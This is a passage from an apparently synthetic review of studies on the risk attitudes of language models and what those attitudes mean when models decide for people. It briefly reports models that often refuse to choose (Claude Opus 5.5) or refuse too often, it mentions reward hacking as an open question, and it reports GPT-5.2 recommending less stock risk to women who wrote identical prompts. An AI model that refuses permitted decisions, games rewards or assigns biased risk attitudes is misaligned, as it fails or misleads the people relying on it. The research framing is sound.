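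The original model's choices among the six gambles had a standard deviation of 1.74, about what picking at random would give, so fine-tuning replaced very scattered answers with consistent ones. The paper's tables also give conflicting figures for how the original model described its risk attitude. In one table, 54% of its valid answers were "risk-neutral", but in another, 61% were "risk-loving" and none were "risk-neutral".

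### The estimate of 2% to 8%

Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B on all three principles. They scored all five models on questions about the principles before and after fine-tuning, and regressed the change in risk-taking on the change in this ethics score. The paper's headline estimate is that a 10% increase in ethics scores reduces risk appetite by 2% to 8%. Here 10% means ten percentage points, and an 8% reduction means investing about $0.81 less of the $10.

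The estimate is based on a sample of five models, regardless of how many times each one answered. The average ethics score rose by 47 points for Mistral, 37 for Llama, 20 for Qwen and 11 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and fell by 2 for GPT-4o. Models whose scores rose a lot probably changed in other ways too. Mistral's accuracy on a sentiment-recognition test, for example, dropped from 70% to 17%. A version fine-tuned on the same number of unrelated questions would help show how much of the caution came from the ethical content.

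The score also probably doesn't measure only ethics. The original Mistral scored between 47% and 56% on the three principles, roughly what guessing between two answers would produce. Llama 3.1 8B scored between 49% and 59%, although Meta had already trained it to refuse harmful requests. Part of the improvement may come from the models learning how to answer this kind of question.

The correlation across models is much weaker evidence. Ouyang and colleagues compared models' risk rankings with a safety ranking by the company Enkrypt AI. Safer models tended to be more cautious, but the safety ranking explained only about 9% of the variation in self-rated willingness to take risks and 8% of the variation in stock investment. Models also differ in size, age and many other ways that could affect both rankings. Some models are clear exceptions, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which invested an average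 of $9.56 of its $10 even though Anthropic emphasises safety training.

The paper's last experiment had the Mistral versions read transcripts of S&P 500 companies' earnings calls and judge whether each company would raise or cut its capital spending. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average judgement was 0.124 for the original, 0.050 for the harmless version and 0.001 for the version trained on all three principles. The last version's judgements were also no longer a statistically significant predictor of actual spending. The researchers see this as excessive caution. But a score of zero can mean either "no change" or "no information is provided", so the model may have found less information in the transcripts rather than become more pessimistic about investment.

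### Comparing stages of training

Another way to study training is to compare a model before and after one stage of it. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave six open-weight models a 13-question survey that financial planners use to score clients' risk tolerance, then repeated it with instructions to be cautious or aggressive. Separately, they had each model choose between two lotteries at a time, fitted many families of utility function to the choices, and checked how well the best one predicted choices left out of the fit.

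| Model | No instruction | Cautious | Aggressive | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pre-trained only | 27.8 | 21.4 | 31.2 | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 25.6 | 14.7 | 42.2 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, pre-trained only | 26.9 | 17.9 | 38.2 | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 22.7 | 15.9 | 44.6 | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 27.8 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24.9 | 21.5 | 31.4 | 60% |

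Instruction tuning lowered the score by 2 points in Llama and 4 in Qwen. This fits the idea that training to be a good assistant makes a model somewhat more cautious, but the change is small, and every model stayed in the survey's "average" category. Wang and colleagues call that category risk-neutral, which is misleading because it is based on the average for people, who are mostly risk-averse.

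The effect on consistency was larger. A utility function predicted the choices of the instruction-tuned models better than those of the pre-trained-only versions. It did worst on the distilled DeepSeek model, which learned by imitating the written reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1. The later-stage models with a poor fit were a mathematics model and a distilled reasoning model, so it would be hasty to blame RLHF, although the paper's abstract says that "RLHF-aligned" models deviate from the fitted utilities.

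Ge and colleagues reach a different conclusion about reasoning models, which in their study chose much like expected-value maximisers. They compared related open-weight models, such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the "Instruct" version of Qwen3-30B with its "Thinking" version. In these comparisons, the version trained for mathematical reasoning followed expected value far more closely. Other parts of training seemed to matter little. Larger models also tended to be closer to expected value than smaller ones, but a small reasoning model could be closer than a leading conversational model.

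The lotteries may explain part of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues used two types of lottery pair, and in one of them both options have the same expected value. A model that chooses by expected value has no reason to prefer either option in such a pair, so no utility function could predict its choice well. A low prediction rate can therefore result from indifference as well as confusion.

The paired comparisons are suggestive, but they don't isolate the effect of mathematical training. A "Thinking" model also writes much more before it answers, so the difference could come from this extra calculation as well as from what the model learned. Developers may also change other training data between two versions. A cleaner experiment would train some copies of one model on mathematics and others on an equal amount of other material, then test all of them with and without written reasoning.

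### From older models to newer ones

The change over time in OpenAI's models fits the mathematical explanation better than the safety one. The scores that Mikaelson and colleagues measured on the 20-token gamble imply that the risk premium of the full-size models fell from 24% in GPT-4.1 (7.57 tokens) to 7% in GPT-5.1 (9.29 tokens). In GPT-5.6 (9.49 tokens), it is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers left built-in reasoning off for all these models, so longer hidden reasoning in the newer ones cannot explain the decline.

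The trend was less regular in the smaller models. The "mini" models rose from 7.23 in the GPT-4 generation to 10.02 in GPT-4.1, and the "nano" models were more cautious in GPT-5.4 than in the earliest version tested. By GPT-5.6, models of all sizes were within half a token of neutrality.

Newer versions of Claude Sonnet, Gemini and DeepSeek were closer to risk-neutral than older ones on gambles with no story attached, as was the case with GPT. But Llama 4 Maverick and GLM-5.2 were more cautious than their predecessors, Llama 3.3 and GLM 4.6.

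Mikaelson and colleagues found evidence that older models could usually calculate expected value but based their choices on the story instead. They took 13,538 answers in which an older or newer model had chosen the option with the lower expected value and compared them with a sample of answers that followed expected value. Two other language models coded the reasoning in each answer without being told which model had written it. The researchers accepted a coding only when the two coders agreed substantially.

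In the answers that went against expected value, most models had still stated an expected value at least 93% of the time, and the figure was rarely wrong. GPT-5.6 (62%), GPT-4o (52%) and Llama 3.3 (31%) stated one less often. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2 all chose against the numbers because of the scenario in a larger share of their answers than their successors did. The newer models appear to differ from the older ones more in how they use the calculation than in their ability to do it.

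So mathematical training may affect risk attitude partly through habit. A model that has practised many problems with one correct answer might treat a gamble as another such problem and ignore the story around it. This is only a plausible guess, because the coders could see what models wrote but not what caused their choices, and developers rarely publish enough about their training to test it.

### Whether safety training makes models cautious

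Most of the model families that Mikaelson and colleagues tested became less cautious as developers did more safety training, which suggests that safety training isn't the main influence on risk attitudes. This doesn't refute Ouyang and colleagues, since safety training could push a model towards caution while mathematical training pushes it further towards neutrality. But a user can't infer a current model's risk attitude from how much safety training it has had.

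Claude Opus 5 is an exception to the trend towards neutrality, and its caution could well come from safety training. It was most cautious in scenarios about an AI system's autonomy, influence, energy supply and computing power. In one answer it wrote that oversight "isn't a cost imposed on me" and described it as a way of catching its own errors. In the eight versions of the token game, by contrast, its choices stayed close to those predicted from its answers to questions that gave only numbers. A general increase in risk aversion would not produce this pattern, which looks more like a concern about particular outcomes.

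But Claude Sonnet 5, from the same developer and generation, shows no such caution in those scenarios. Anthropic may have trained the two models differently, or similar training may have had different effects on them. Either way, Opus 5's caution is a good reason not to assume that models automatically become risk neutral as they become more capable.

### Instructions and personas

The simplest way to change a model's risk attitude is to tell it what attitude to adopt. The model calculates its logits from the whole prompt, including this instruction, and the effect lasts only while the instruction stays there. The one-line personas described earlier worked this way, as did the cautious and aggressive instructions in the survey by Wang and colleagues.

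Instruction-tuned models responded the most. The gap between the cautious and aggressive scores was 27 points for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 29 for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, compared with 10 and 20 for the versions with only pre-training. Specialised training seems to reduce the gap, which was only 8 points for the Qwen mathematics model and 10 for the distilled DeepSeek model.

Instructions work well for making a model take more or less risk, but poorly for setting an exact amount. Ouyang and colleagues told the original Mistral that it was a "risk-neutral agent". A risk-neutral investor would put everything into the stock fund, which has the higher average return, and score 10. Mistral scored 4.32, down from 5.84 without any instruction. Given the same instruction, two of the fine-tuned versions rated their willingness to take risks at 5 out of 10 every time. The models seem to have treated "neutral"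 as the middle of the scale. Asking directly for choices based on expected value would probably work better.

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that alignment creates a caution that instructions "cannot easily" override. The version of Mistral trained on all three principles did behave this way. With no instruction, it invested $1.05 of its $10, and it invested nothing whether they called it risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. Its score for stocks was 3.61 as a risk-averse agent and only slightly higher, 3.92, as a risk-loving one.

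The harmless version, though, responded strongly to instructions about risk. It invested $9.00 when told to be risk-loving and $0.10 when told to be risk-averse, a wider range than the original's $8.76 and $1.78. The instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models also responded strongly. Together, these results suggest that safety training doesn't generally make models ignore such instructions. Repeated training on a very small set of examples may have made one version of Mistral less responsive to them.

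A user can also put example choices in the prompt and let the model infer the attitude behind them. Wang and colleagues found this approach unstable and got the most stable and effective control by retraining the model.

### Steering internal activations

Steering changes a model's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next, while the model is answering, without changing the prompt or the trained parameters. Researchers look for a direction in the activations that corresponds to a trait, then add a multiple of that direction to the activations.

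*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* used its map of Gemma 2 9B's preferences to find such a direction. Adding it made the model's answers more or less risk-seeking, as the researchers intended. Researchers can vary the strength of this effect continuously, which is harder to do with prompts because there is no obvious wording halfway between "cautious" and "very cautious".

But the multiplier doesn't directly set the risk-aversion parameter β, so a researcher who wants a particular β would have to try several multipliers, estimate β at each one, and repeat the work for every new model. Steering also requires access to the activations, so customers who use GPT or Claude through an ordinary API can't do it themselves.

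### Fine-tuning to a chosen β

Fine-tuning can aim at a number. Buchanan and Foster chose a target risk-aversion parameter, β\*, and trained Llama 3.1 8B to reproduce the choice probabilities that it implies. For each pair of portfolios they calculated a target for the gap between the logits of the two answers:

target gap = κ · (Δμ − β\* · ΔR)

Δμ is the difference in expected return and ΔR is the difference in average squared return, as before. Training then adjusted the model's parameters to bring its actual gap closer to the target.

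In the earlier choice between a 6% return with a 20% deviation and a 12% return with a 35% deviation, the original Llama would pick the riskier portfolio about 48% of the time, based on the estimates of β and κ. The version with a target of 0.0001, which is almost risk-neutral, would pick it more than 99% of the time, and the version with a target of 0.0045 would pick it about 78% of the time.

Matching the target gaps was not enough to make the model choose consistently. An earlier attempt at the 0.0001 target reached the right β but still favoured one of two identical portfolios, and adding an inferior third option changed its odds considerably. Buchanan and Foster therefore added penalties for preferring a label, answering with something other than a permitted letter, having circular preferences and reacting to an inferior third option. With these penalties, training took less than an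 hour for one target and about two and a half hours for the other.

| Target β | Estimated β | Standard error | Distance from target, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 0.000003 | about 4 |
| 0.0045 | 0.004560 | 0.000017 | about 3.5 |

The paper says that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but by its own standard errors, both fall outside. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, which gives roughly 0.000081 to 0.000093 in one case and 0.00453 to 0.00459 in the other.

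The misses are tiny in economic terms. For a portfolio with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, they change the equivalent sure return by about 0.01 and 0.06 percentage points. The result also suggests that the estimator is accurate, since it came very close to a β the researchers had chosen in advance.

Both targets are lower than the original model's β of 0.0091, although the paper calls 0.0045 the "more risk-averse" one. The experiment therefore made Llama less risk-averse both times. There is no obvious reason why the method would fail to make a model more risk-averse, but that still needs to be tested.

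A bigger limitation is how similar the test was to the training. Buchanan and Foster tested the new models on menus they had not used in training, but these menus again offered two portfolios described by expected return and standard deviation, with values inside the training range. They do not report a test with new wording, written reasoning or a subject other than portfolios. They also do not report whether the models still follow an instruction to take more or less risk.

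Prompt wording matters especially for this model, because switching to the compact prompt lowered its β from 0.0091 to 0.00015 before any fine-tuning, close to the almost risk-neutral target. A client who paid for a model with a β of 0.0045 would need to know that this value holds under the same change of prompt.

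## What the differences mean when a model decides for someone

People who delegate a decision cannot spell out every trade-off. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks an AI agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent might buy a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover because the traveller did not think to rule that out. The instruction also leaves open how much risk to take. If the cheapest ticket has a tight connection, the agent has to weigh the saving against the chance of a missed flight, and without guidance it will apply its default attitude to risk.

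Changing vendors or upgrading to a newer model can therefore change how much risk a person or firm takes when a model decides for them, even if no one chose that change. A firm whose software always used OpenAI's newest full-size model would have moved from a clearly cautious model, GPT-4.1, to a nearly risk-neutral one, GPT-5.6. A firm that moved from Claude Opus 5 to Claude Opus 5.5 might find that the new model doesn't make some decisions at all, because it often refused to choose when Mikaelson and colleagues tested it. Models from one developer can differ as much as models from rival developers, so the vendor's name is a poor guide to how a model will behave.

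Delegation is already common, at least in the form of advice. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which around half of adults in the US and the UK report using language models for financial guidance. Some agents also close deals themselves. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude interviewed employees about belongings they might want to sell, and AI models then did all the trading for them in a week-long office marketplace.

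### The cost of a mismatch

Suppose a principal divides their savings between a safe asset and a risky one that returns 5 percentage points more on average, with a standard deviation of 20%. The standard rule for the share to put in the risky asset, which goes back to the economist Robert Merton, is

share = excess return / (relative risk aversion × variance)

For a principal with relative risk aversion of 2.3, the share is 0.05 / (2.3 × 0.04), or 54%. A model acting with a risk aversion of 0.8 would choose 156%, which requires borrowing. If the principal doesn't allow borrowing, the model would invest everything.

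A portfolio's certainty equivalent for the principal, measured above the safe rate, is

share × excess return − ½ × relative risk aversion × share² × variance

For this principal, the 54% portfolio is worth 1.36 percentage points a year and the all-in portfolio 0.40, so the mismatch reduces the value by 0.96 points. The table adds three other mismatches. Its risk-aversion values correspond to Buchanan and Foster's estimates of β: 0.8 for GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 4.5 Haiku, 1.4 for GPT-4o, and 2.3 for Ministral 3 8B.

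| Principal's risk aversion | Model's risk aversion | Best share for the principal | Share the model picks | Cost per year, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 0.8 | 54% | 100% | 0.96 |
| 2.3 | 1.4 | 54% | 89% | 0.56 |
| 1.4 | 0.8 | 89% | 100% | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 2.3 | 100% | 54% | 1.16 |

A small mismatch causes little loss because the loss grows with the square of the error in the share. A person whose attitude to risk matched GPT-4o's would lose almost nothing by using GPT-4o mini for this decision. The last row shows that too much caution can cause as large a loss as too much risk.

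On savings of $100,000, the first mismatch is as bad for this principal as losing about $960 a year. The all-in portfolio earns 2.3 percentage points more on average than the 54% portfolio, but this principal would not consider that enough to make up for the extra risk. In a year one standard deviation below average, the all-in portfolio trails the safe asset by 15 points and the 54% portfolio trails it by about 8.

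The calculation assumes that relative risk aversion is the same at every level of wealth, that the average return and variance are known and constant, and that rebalancing is continuous and free. It also leaves out other income, and someone with a secure salary could usually hold more of the risky asset.

It is much less certain that a model would apply this rule at all. Buchanan and Foster asked models to pick one of two ready-made portfolios, not to set the shares themselves. Choukhmane and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 often relied on simple rules of thumb when it gave financial advice. Its figures bunched at round numbers, and it let portfolios drift with the market instead of rebalancing them. The costs in the table therefore assume that a model's choices on single menus carry over to allocations, which nobody has established.

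### Whose attitude to apply

Philosophers disagree about whether a delegate should take the risks the principal would take. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (Thoma, 2023) describes a patient with two possible treatments. One is certain to shorten the patient's life by two years, and the other has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years. The second shortens it by 1.8 years on average, so a risk-neutral patient would take it, but refusing it seems reasonable too.

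Thoma distinguishes three views of how someone else should choose for the patient. On the deferential view, the delegate follows the patient's own attitude to risk. On the permissive view, the delegate may follow any reasonable attitude, including their own. On the view she calls "required", the delegate must follow the one correct attitude for such choices, which might be risk neutrality or caution, whatever either person prefers.

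Suppose a model takes a gamble for a patient who would have refused it, and the patient loses no years of life. Whether the patient has lost anything else depends on why they would have refused. If their caution was only a strategy for living longer, they have everything they wanted. If they also cared about not facing such a gamble, they have lost something even though it ended well.

Thoma argues that the usual reasons for respecting someone's goals also apply to risk attitudes of the second kind, but less clearly to those of the first. She compares the first kind to a shopper's habit of always taking the left of two identical lettuces, which a friend shopping for them has no duty to copy. Some cautious people might even prefer a delegate who takes more risks than they would.

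*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) applies these views to AI and distinguishes a proxy agent, which represents the user, from an off-the-shelf tool, which only has to produce good results. An assistant that sends emails and arranges meetings in someone's name is a proxy and should share that person's attitude to risk. For a tool, the developer can set the attitude or limit the range of attitudes.

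Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest, for example, that a developer could offer several travel assistants with different levels of caution and publish how often each one's users missed flights and how long they waited at airports. This seems practical, because users can compare missed flights and waiting times without understanding utility functions.

The law for human financial advisers comes close to the deferential view. The EU's MiFID II directive requires firms that give investment advice or manage portfolios to find out a client's risk tolerance and ability to bear losses, and to recommend investments that fit both. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Best Interest includes risk tolerance in the customer profile that brokers must consider. A chatbot that recommends a fund without asking about risk skips a step that human advisers must take, though whether such rules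 bind the developer of a general-purpose chatbot is a separate legal question.

### A cautious default for strangers

Often the delegate doesn't know the principal's attitude to risk. The philosopher Lara Buchak holds that the delegate should then apply the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable, a view that Thoma and Clatterbuck and colleagues both discuss. In her example, a carpool driver discovers that the seat belts in the back don't work. The driver would need everyone's permission to set off anyway, but doesn't need permission to get the belts repaired and arrive late, even if all the passengers would have preferred to take the risk.

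Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this rule counts the harm of a loss but not the harm of a missed gain. Treating a loss as worse than a missed gain already assumes a strong form of risk aversion, which is the point in dispute. The cost example supports their objection, because a bold principal with a cautious model loses slightly more than a cautious principal with a bold model. Caution therefore isn't automatically the safer mistake. The seat belt case is persuasive mainly because it weighs a risk of death against a short delay, while a decision about savings involves money on both sides.

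Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, argues that someone choosing for another person may sometimes be justified in taking a riskier option even when it doesn't have the highest expected utility. This is easiest to justify when that person has only bad options. A safe choice that is certain to leave them in poverty may be harder to defend to them than a gamble that might have lifted them out of it.

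Another argument, which Thoma attributes to Luc Bovens, is that delegates may choose more cautiously than the principal would because they would feel responsible if things went badly. This applies more naturally to a model's developer than to the model, since the developer can lose a lawsuit or its reputation. Clatterbuck and colleagues accept that developers' own attitudes to risk should carry some weight, because developers share responsibility for what their agents do. But developers have a conflict of interest, because making a model very cautious to protect themselves causes bolder users to miss opportunities, perhaps without ever noticing.

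In a meta-analysis by Polman and Wu that Thoma cites, people were more cautious for others than for themselves in some contexts and bolder in others. Their decisions for others also had little to do with their predictions of what those others would choose. We therefore can't say that models that are more cautious when they choose for a human are acting as people do when they choose for each other.

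### Many small bets

Maximizing expected value is easiest to defend when a delegate makes many small, independent decisions. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of a coin toss that pays $1,000 on heads and loses $750 on tails. Many people would refuse one toss but accept a hundred. Each toss gains $125 on average (they give $250, apparently by mistake), so a hundred tosses gain $12,500 on average, with only about a 7% chance of losing money overall.

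A purchasing agent that places hundreds of small orders for a firm is in a similar position. If it pays well above the expected loss to insure each delivery, the firm will almost certainly be worse off by the end of the year. The newest models are close to risk neutral, which is a good default for this kind of work.

Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, extends the argument from one user's decisions to those of a whole fleet of systems. In her example, an automated rescue centre can send its team to one accident and save one person for certain, or to another and have a 50% chance of saving three. Someone facing this choice once could reasonably save the one, but a designer settles many such cases at once. Over 100 independent cases, always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always taking the gamble saves 150 on average, with less than a 1 in 2,000 chance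 of saving fewer than 100.

Thoma concludes that designers have to decide whom a system acts for before they can decide how it should treat risk. If it acts for individual users, it should allow for their caution, even though the overall results will almost certainly be worse. A system that acts for the designer or for society should be risk-neutral, which means it will make choices for some users that they would not have made themselves.

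This argument is weaker for retirement savings than for rescues or purchases. The average outcome across all users is good, but a lucky user's gains don't compensate an unlucky user unless someone pools them.

Each year's return applies to the whole account, so investing over a long horizon isn't a series of small bets either. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that someone who makes the safe choice for every investment is exceedingly likely to end up with far less. But with the figures from the cost example and returns that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a person who puts everything in the risky asset still has about a 21% chance of ending 30 years with less than the safe asset would have paid. Under the same assumptions, the best share in the risky asset for the cautious principal is 54% over both one year and 30.

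### Telling the model or showing it

For a model to follow the principal's own attitude to risk, the principal has to communicate it. Ellis and Huang compared doing this through example choices and through written instructions. They had 267 people choose between lotteries in 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them, with a real bonus at stake. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 was given a person's 13 choices, and another was given only the written instructions. Each then predicted what the person would choose in 13 new pairs.

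| What the prediction used | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two of the person's choices on easy pairs | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |
| A value of r fitted to the 13 choices, without a language model | 75% |

Showing a model some of the person's choices worked better than giving it written instructions, but only by three percentage points, or less than half a choice out of 13. Either kind of information helped by more than three points. Two choices worked as well as the written instructions if they came from difficult pairs or from pairs designed to expose departures from expected utility theory. An app could ask for two such choices in under a minute.

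The written instructions did worse mainly because people found them hard to write. People's instructions averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's. People used words such as "highest" and "chance" about five times as often as Claude did. Claude used "expected" and "value" about seven times as often as people did.

The advantage of showing was largest for people whose choices departed most from expected utility theory. For example, someone might prefer a sure prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller one. A person can make both choices without being able to state a rule that covers them.

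People were poor judges of which method suited them. When one agent predicted better than the other, only 56% of people had chosen to delegate to it, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Testing both methods on a few choices that the model hasn't seen would be more reliable than asking users which one they want.

The choice of model can also affect what an agent does when a principal's written instructions conflict with their past choices. When Ellis and Huang tested such conflicts, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. The researchers attribute this gap to differences in training, which is plausible but untested.

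A simple formula with a fitted r predicted people's choices as well as Claude did. A firm could therefore estimate a client's risk aversion from a short questionnaire and fine-tune a model to match it, or apply the formula directly where the odds are known. Most real decisions don't come with stated odds, and the experiment doesn't show how well either method would work for them.

### Evidence from negotiation and financial advice

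Differences in how people instruct agents also affect results outside lottery experiments. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) studied a marketplace in which people wrote instructions for agents that bought and sold on their behalf. The writers' gender and personality helped predict how well the agents did, although the agents had no information about either. The researchers call the ability to get an agent to pursue one's own goals "machine fluency", and found that it varied significantly between people. According to Imas, results were, if anything, more spread out than when people negotiated directly, contrary to predictions that agents would make outcomes more alike.

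Choukhmane and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's financial advice similarly depends on who writes the prompt. They asked 1,000 US adults to write one prompt describing their finances, one asking for advice on spending, and one asking for advice on investing. They gave these prompts to the model, updating the financial details each simulated year, and simulated the lives of people who always followed its advice.

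The advice was mostly sensible. Nearly everyone would have owned diversified stock funds, with the share in stocks falling after age 45, and would have had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30. Average wealth at 60 was about 5% higher when the simulation used prompts written by men rather than women, and the gap between people with high and low financial literacy was similar. GPT-5.2 consistently recommended a lower share in stocks for prompts by women and by people with low financial literacy.

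To find out why, the researchers took prompts that didn't reveal the writer's gender and added a label such as "I am a man." About two-thirds of the gender gap in diversified stocks came from differences in what men and women wrote. The other third came from the label alone, so GPT-5.2 recommended more risk for a man than for a woman who had written the same thing. Labels for race made essentially no difference.

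The part of the gap that comes from the label shows a model filling in a risk attitude that the principal never stated. The model might be guessing from average differences between men and women, but a woman who wants more risk than average would get worse advice as a result. Stating her preference would probably help. Choukhmane and colleagues cite a comparison by Rumpf and colleagues in which language models responded far more strongly to risk preferences than people or professional advisers did, although the models' recommendations also varied a good deal by chance.

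The main results were similar with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and with GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer OpenAI model. For ordinary financial advice, what the user writes may matter more than which leading model answers, though three models from two developers are too few to be sure. The study is a simulation, so it can't show how many people would follow the advice or what they would do in a falling market.

### Many principals, few models

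When millions of people delegate decisions to a handful of models, a model's attitude to risk can affect other people as well as its users. Buchanan and Foster argue that this attitude then shapes how a market allocates resources. Clatterbuck and colleagues worry that a few companies could in effect make decisions that millions of people used to make separately.

If everyone in a market delegated to one model, and an upgrade lowered its relative risk aversion from 2.3 to 0.8, all its users would want to raise their share in the risky asset at the same time. Using the figures from the cost example, that share would go from 54% to 100%, an 84% increase in demand. If users were spread evenly over four models that all started at 54%, and only one changed, demand would rise by 21%. The actual shift would be smaller, because the added demand would raise the asset's price and make it less attractive.

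Shared risks also undermine the argument for risk neutrality over many bets. If 100 users each bet on a different coin toss, the group has about a 7% chance of losing money overall. If they all bet on the same toss, the chance is 50%. A developer whose model puts every user into the same stock market is closer to the second case.

There is some evidence that the conditions for this problem exist. Choukhmane and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 recommended more saving and fewer stocks when a prompt mentioned uncertainty about the economy. This is reasonable advice for one household, but in a crisis many users would mention the economy on the same day, and the model might tell them all to reduce their holdings. GPT-5.2's failure to rebalance could make this worse, because investors who rebalance buy stocks after prices fall.

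The idea that language models will destabilise markets is still conjecture. Clatterbuck and colleagues point to flash crashes in markets dominated by high-frequency trading, but those systems trade in fractions of a second and work very differently from a chatbot that advises households. The marketplace experiment by Imas, Lee and Misra also suggests that agents can keep behaving differently from one another when people give them different instructions, though it concerned negotiation rather than investment.

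Differences between models could help to spread risk, since users of a cautious model might keep their investments while users of a bolder one bought or sold. This benefit may be shrinking, because most of the newest models choose close to expected value. Mikaelson and colleagues also suggest that leading models may be moving towards two extremes, with some stubbornly risk-neutral and others so cautious that they refuse too often. However, models with the same attitude to risk would take the same risks only if they also had similar beliefs about which investments will do well, and none of the lottery studies measures those beliefs.

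### Whether lottery answers predict what agents do

Mikaelson and colleagues warn that a model's answers about lotteries may not predict how it will act as an agent. They leave to future research the question of whether the models' risk profiles predict behavior such as reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut its developers didn't intend.

Studies of other kinds of preference give some reason to doubt that a model's lottery choices predict how it will decide for someone. Wang and colleagues cite Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), who found a substantial gap between the values language models state and the actions they take when those values are at stake. *Mind the Gap* cites similar evidence from Salecha and colleagues (2024). Neither result is about risk, and a choice between two lotteries is already closer to behaviour than a statement such as "I value honesty".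 The evidence is therefore a reason to test whether lottery choices predict these decisions, but it doesn't show that they fail to.

A lottery question states the odds, but an agent booking flights has to notice that a connection is tight and estimate the chance of missing it. A model that is cautious when the odds are stated could still act recklessly as an agent because it overlooked a risk.

Real tasks usually involve several kinds of outcome. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose passenger hates being late, so the car drives 30 miles per hour over the speed limit to be sure of arriving on time. The car is very risk-averse about lateness but very risk-seeking about accidents, and a single parameter estimated from gambles over money can't describe both attitudes.

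Wang and colleagues got closer to actual behaviour by making models carry out the tasks they chose. The 20 models they tested, from ten providers, all had similar preferences. This suggests that differences between developers can be small when choices have consequences, although these choices had nothing to do with risk.

A comparable test for risk would have the same models answer Buchanan and Foster's portfolio menus, then manage a simulated savings account for several years with no mention of risk in the instructions. If β predicts behavior in the second task, models with a higher β should keep less of the account in the risky asset. With only the twelve models that Buchanan and Foster measured, the correlation would have to be stronger than about −0.58 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the test could easily miss a moderate link.
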